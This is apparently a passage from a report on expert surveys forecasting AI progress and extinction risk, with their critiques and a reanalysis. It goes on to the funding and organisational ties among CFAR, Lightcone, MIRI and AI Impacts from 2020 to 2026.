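| Response rate | Somewhat above 15% | About 17% | 15% |
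| 50% chance of machines doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of machines doing every occupation better | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025 and covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed in the six years after 2016, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

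In 2023 respondents also forecast when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of 39 narrower tasks. The longest wait, 27 years, was for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a later forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. That exercise was open to anyone and left out physical work, so its date is not directly comparable with 2047.

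### How far the wording moved the answers

The most striking example is the 69-year gap between the 2023 dates for tasks and occupations. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better should also be able to do every job, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. One possible reason is that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver.

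Forecasts also differed greatly depending on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within a fixed number of years. For machines doing every task, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

The risk questions varied less. Everyone was asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that somebody would build it. Each person was also meant to receive one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 answers were:

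| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 19% | 51% |

The last estimate should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. The medians are still close enough to show that most respondents did not dismiss the risk, but they are not a reliable estimate of its size.

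### A different analysis of the same data

In December 2024, Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He combined the questions about tasks and occupations because he found that people reported the earlier date, from the tasks question, far more often. He also took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean. His combined forecast reached 50% in 2073, between the original dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

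Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, and had very little confidence in his choice of the median. So 2073 doesn't correct the earlier dates, but it does show how much a headline date depends on decisions made after the survey closes. He also criticised the type of curve the original researchers used, which cannot always pass through all three of a person's points, but replacing it barely changed the combined results.

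Adamczewski was most confident about the need to show how much respondents disagreed. Many put the chance of full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100 close to zero, and many others put it close to 100%, so an average of the two groups matches hardly anyone's opinion. He recommended giving a range instead, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

### Does the survey exaggerate the danger?

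Several researchers made this objection to Scientific American after the 5% figure made headlines in January 2024. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect catastrophe, and objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

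Others questioned the survey's sample and funding. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that Grace had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply. Some critics pointed to funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival.

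Grace replied at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on 31 October 2025. Her invitation had described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have joined or refused because of the questions on extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. In 2022 she had tried invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though this was not a careful experiment. She said that funding for such work was easy to find and that much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias.

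Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment. An influx of worried activists therefore cannot explain the figure. But the same result supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents had not carefully analysed the risk, since many had barely thought about the subject before giving an estimate.

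Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they are still useful, because people often used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. This claim is more modest than the headlines, and the evidence supports it. She also concedes that respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction, which partly grants van Erven's point about vagueness.

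Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, in a survey that asked about concerns in a more open way, most of nearly 4,000 researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. The two surveys' findings are compatible, since someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about other things. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios.

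Grace has been slower to publish the fourth round. In July 2025, in the discussion of *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), she wrote that the 2024 results "should be out soon", and in October she said again that they were coming soon. They had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by January 2026, and she does not seem to have published them since.

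## How far each organisation stands apart from MIRI, 2020 to 2026

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $375,000 as an "exit grant", enough for about a year of running costs. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it was ending its support. It wrote that it valued CFAR's workshops mainly because they drew talented people into effective altruism, which it hoped would lead them to more useful careers.

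A survey from the same year suggests that CFAR was an expensive way of doing this. Open Philanthropy asked people whose work it valued which organisations had helped them, gave more weight to those it expected to have the most impact, and compared the answers with what each organisation had cost. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong (the current spelling of Less Wrong). He published these results in a fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka, 2024):

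| Organisation | Cost per point of impact |
| --- | --- |
| SPARC, the high-school camp | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

The estimate is too favourable to SPARC because it ignores the value of volunteers' time, and volunteers do most of the work there. It is unclear whether the survey influenced the exit grant. Open Philanthropy did continue to fund SPARC, and its list of grants to the *Center for Applied Rationality* includes $700,000 for the camp in 2022.

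The pandemic then stopped CFAR's workshops. In June 2020, in a reply to *How is it going with CFAR* (2020), CFAR said it was "on sabbatical" and had already planned to take a couple of months off that year. By September it had begun a trial of individual coaching. Its next full workshops were four in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* (2022) says they were free partly because they were new and experimental.

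Salamon wrote in 2022 that in practice she had been trying to help MIRI recruit for research programmes it had since discontinued. By then CFAR had a core staff of four, all part-time. She later added that a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would reduce the danger in some other way. CFAR had been legally separate from MIRI since 2012, but had relied on it for much of its purpose and its appeal to donors.

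### What Salamon thought had gone wrong

Salamon gave her explanation, which she described as personal guesswork, in *Comment reply* (Salamon, 2022). She thought CFAR had made less progress than people might have hoped towards a kind of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI risk. CFAR had mostly chosen which classes to keep by whether instructors found them convincing and students liked them and seemed changed by them. Checking whether a class helped anyone solve a problem outside the workshop was slower and less rewarding, so instructors drifted towards classes that skipped this check.

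Concern about AI made the problem worse. Nobody could tell soon enough whether a technique made AI safer, but CFAR could quickly see whether it moved people into AI safety careers or made them likely to defer to MIRI.

Salamon's main example is internal double crux, a technique she developed. In a 90-minute exercise, participants talked through with themselves whether AI risk was real, to reconcile their abstract beliefs with what they actually expected to happen. She had based it partly on the way mathematicians go back over a proof until they can see why the theorem has to be true, but she featured it prominently in AIRCS and the summer fellows programme largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She came to suspect that people used it to talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One man who had burnt out working on AI safety did the exercise,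 stopped worrying about going back, and burnt out again about a year later.

Salamon also acknowledged that AIRCS was partly a recruiting aid for MIRI. MIRI kept some of its research private, so participants could not judge it directly. She therefore tried to make the workshops impressive, hoping people would judge MIRI by the quality of thinking they saw there.

This is one person's recollection and CFAR took no new measurements to test it, but Salamon had little to gain from exaggerating her own failings. It also fits what the lawyer who argued for neutrality told her in 2016, when he or she warned that CFAR could be expected to favour methods that supported its staff's worries about AI. But Salamon thought that programmes to help MIRI's research sometimes gave CFAR the practical test it otherwise lacked. Focusing, a technique for putting a vague feeling into words, gained standing at CFAR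 partly because it had helped with research.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, was harsher in the discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (Salamon, 2025), where he wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said that some staff had pursued agendas they did not always disclose and had not reliably put participants' interests first, although he thought that for more than 95% of participants this had not been a problem. He gave no names or incidents, and one reader objected that CFAR could not answer such a general accusation. Salamon's account partly supports him. She has written that she was frightened about AI all the time in those years, took too narrow an interest in participants, and was trying to make progress on AI risk through them.

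### CFAR as a sponsor of other projects

CFAR sponsored Lightcone, as MIRI sponsored AI Impacts. Habryka repeatedly confirmed that Lightcone was legally part of CFAR but made its own decisions. The two had no managers in common and shared only the person who handled their taxes and expenses.

Lightcone, which CFAR sponsored, was far larger than CFAR's own work. Lightcone spent about $10.5 million in the year it did most of the renovation of Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, and $3.2 million of that remained as added property value. CFAR received a sponsorship fee, which Habryka listed among Lightcone's overheads without giving the amount.

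As Lightcone's sponsor, CFAR was also probably exposed to a claim over money that Lightcone had chosen how to spend. Lightcone had received about $4 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's estate sued to recover money. According to Habryka's appeal, Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn and a partner organisation provided $1.7 million towards the settlement.

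Habryka then set up a separate charity. He wrote on Manifund's fundraising page *Lightcone Infrastructure* that many of his staff would move to the charity with him and that others would at first work for it on contract from CFAR. Lightcone went from sponsored project to spin-off, which AI Impacts does not appear to have done.

### The return to workshops

In *CFAR is running an experimental mini-workshop* (2025), CFAR advertised a three-day trial workshop for that June and assured readers, "We're not dead!" Full workshops followed in California that November and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. CFAR also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because it no longer wanted to look like the only proper center for the subject.

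The format of CFAR's workshops has barely changed. According to *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (Salamon, 2025), about 25 participants still spend four and a half days together, with roughly eight hours of classes a day, and most of the older techniques remain. One exception is internal double crux, which CFAR stopped teaching at its main workshops shortly before the pause in 2020. Salamon now thinks it often does harm.

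The main addition is a set of classes on what Salamon calls "who-ness". She has no exact definition, but uses the word for things like pride in one's work and the energy people get when someone notices a detail they took care over. John Salvatier, a past contributor to AI Impacts, taught a class on pride. Another class covered the habit of answering an easier question instead of a hard one. Participants noticed which easy questions they were using to judge one another, then checked those judgements by talking to each other.

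One reader asked why CFAR had not tried weekly courses or clearly measurable experiments instead. The reply was that people take about two days to settle in, and that CFAR wants to create a social setting where people think well together as much as it wants to train individuals. This explains the length of the workshops but doesn't solve CFAR's old measurement problem. Salamon listed what data to collect among the unsolved puzzles.

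Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, compared with a standard price of $3,900 before the pause. Salamon hoped these fees would roughly cover costs, but the November workshop lost about $28,400. In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000 available and expected these net costs for 2026:

| Activity | Expected net cost |
| --- | --- |
| Four workshops | $130,600 |
| Administration | $72,000 |
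| Developing classes | $25,000 |
| Bodega Bay venue, after bookings and savings | $20,000 to $50,000 |

CFAR estimated that it needed another $200,000 in donations to reach the end of 2026 comfortably. It was unlikely to get this from its former main funder. Habryka wrote in 2024 that Good Ventures, which pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, would no longer support work to build the rationality community. Salamon said she would close CFAR rather than go back to the old way of raising money.

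CFAR evidently found enough to continue. It scheduled a workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026, and on 3 December announced another for 23 to 27 March 2027 in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) described the event as a small convention for people who pursue rationality as a hobby.

CFAR no longer appears to run any joint programme with MIRI. AIRCS ended in 2020, and Salamon says CFAR's work is no longer designed to recruit people into AI safety or persuade them to support particular policies. But CFAR's board had the same members in 2022 as in 2013 (Salamon, Jesse Liptrap and Michael Blume), according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*.

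### MIRI's turn to advocacy

MIRI no longer concentrates on the technical research that CFAR used to recruit for. In its 2024 tax return, it described two main activities, AI governance research and public outreach, which together cost about $5 million. Its researchers wrote about topics such as how countries could verify international agreements on AI development. Its communications staff explained the risk of human extinction to policymakers and the public, including on PBS News Hour. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024 and took in only $1.5 million, so it relied mainly on its reserves and ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million. MIRI now has less use for summer courses in mathematics, but evidence about what AI researchers expect could still help it persuade policymakers and the public.

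### Where AI Impacts stands

In late November 2026 AI Impacts still described itself on its website as "based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". It listed Grace as its only researcher and Caitlin Elizondo and Jimmy Rintjema as support staff. It also named 18 past contributors, including Harlan Stewart, who worked with Grace on the 2023 survey paper. The team may have shrunk partly for lack of money, since Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of August 2023 would have run out in about August 2025. The project is still active, however, and resumed blogging in May 2026.

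Donors to AI Impacts still give their money to MIRI. In June 2026, the project's donation page automatically marked online gifts as being for AI Impacts. Donors sending a cheque had to make it payable to MIRI and write "For AI Impacts" on it. Parts of the page were old, including an appeal for funds to last through 2023, but the postal address matched the one on MIRI's 2024 return, signed in November 2025.

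Rintjema, who helps to run AI Impacts, signed the return as MIRI's chief financial officer and so also oversees the sponsor's accounts.

MIRI's figures are harder to interpret. It reported contributions of $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024, while the main grants to AI Impacts in 2023 came to about $1.3 million. If MIRI included all of that grant money in its contributions for those two years, the grants would make up nearly three-quarters of the total. That is possible, but some of the money may have arrived later or may not have gone through MIRI, or MIRI may have recorded it as funds held for somebody else. MIRI attributed all its programme spending in 2024 to governance research and outreach, with no separate line for AI Impacts.

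None of these documents shows a legal separation. AI Impacts could have left without updating its website, but there is no evidence that it has, and its own description and its instructions to donors both suggest that it hasn't. It is probably still a sponsored project without legal independence.

AI Impacts has raised most of its money outside MIRI, but MIRI receives the donations. AI Impacts would need a new sponsor or its own charitable status to stop relying on MIRI for this. With only one researcher, it would probably find doing its own accounts and tax returns a heavy burden.

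AI Impacts seems most independent of MIRI in deciding what to study and publish. Grace leads the research, and there is no sign that MIRI signs off on her conclusions. In December 2022 she published an essay arguing that people should seriously consider slowing down AI. Habryka wrote on Manifund that the essay preceded, and may have helped cause, a large shift in strategy among people working on AI risk. Grace may therefore have influenced MIRI's thinking at least as much as MIRI influenced hers.
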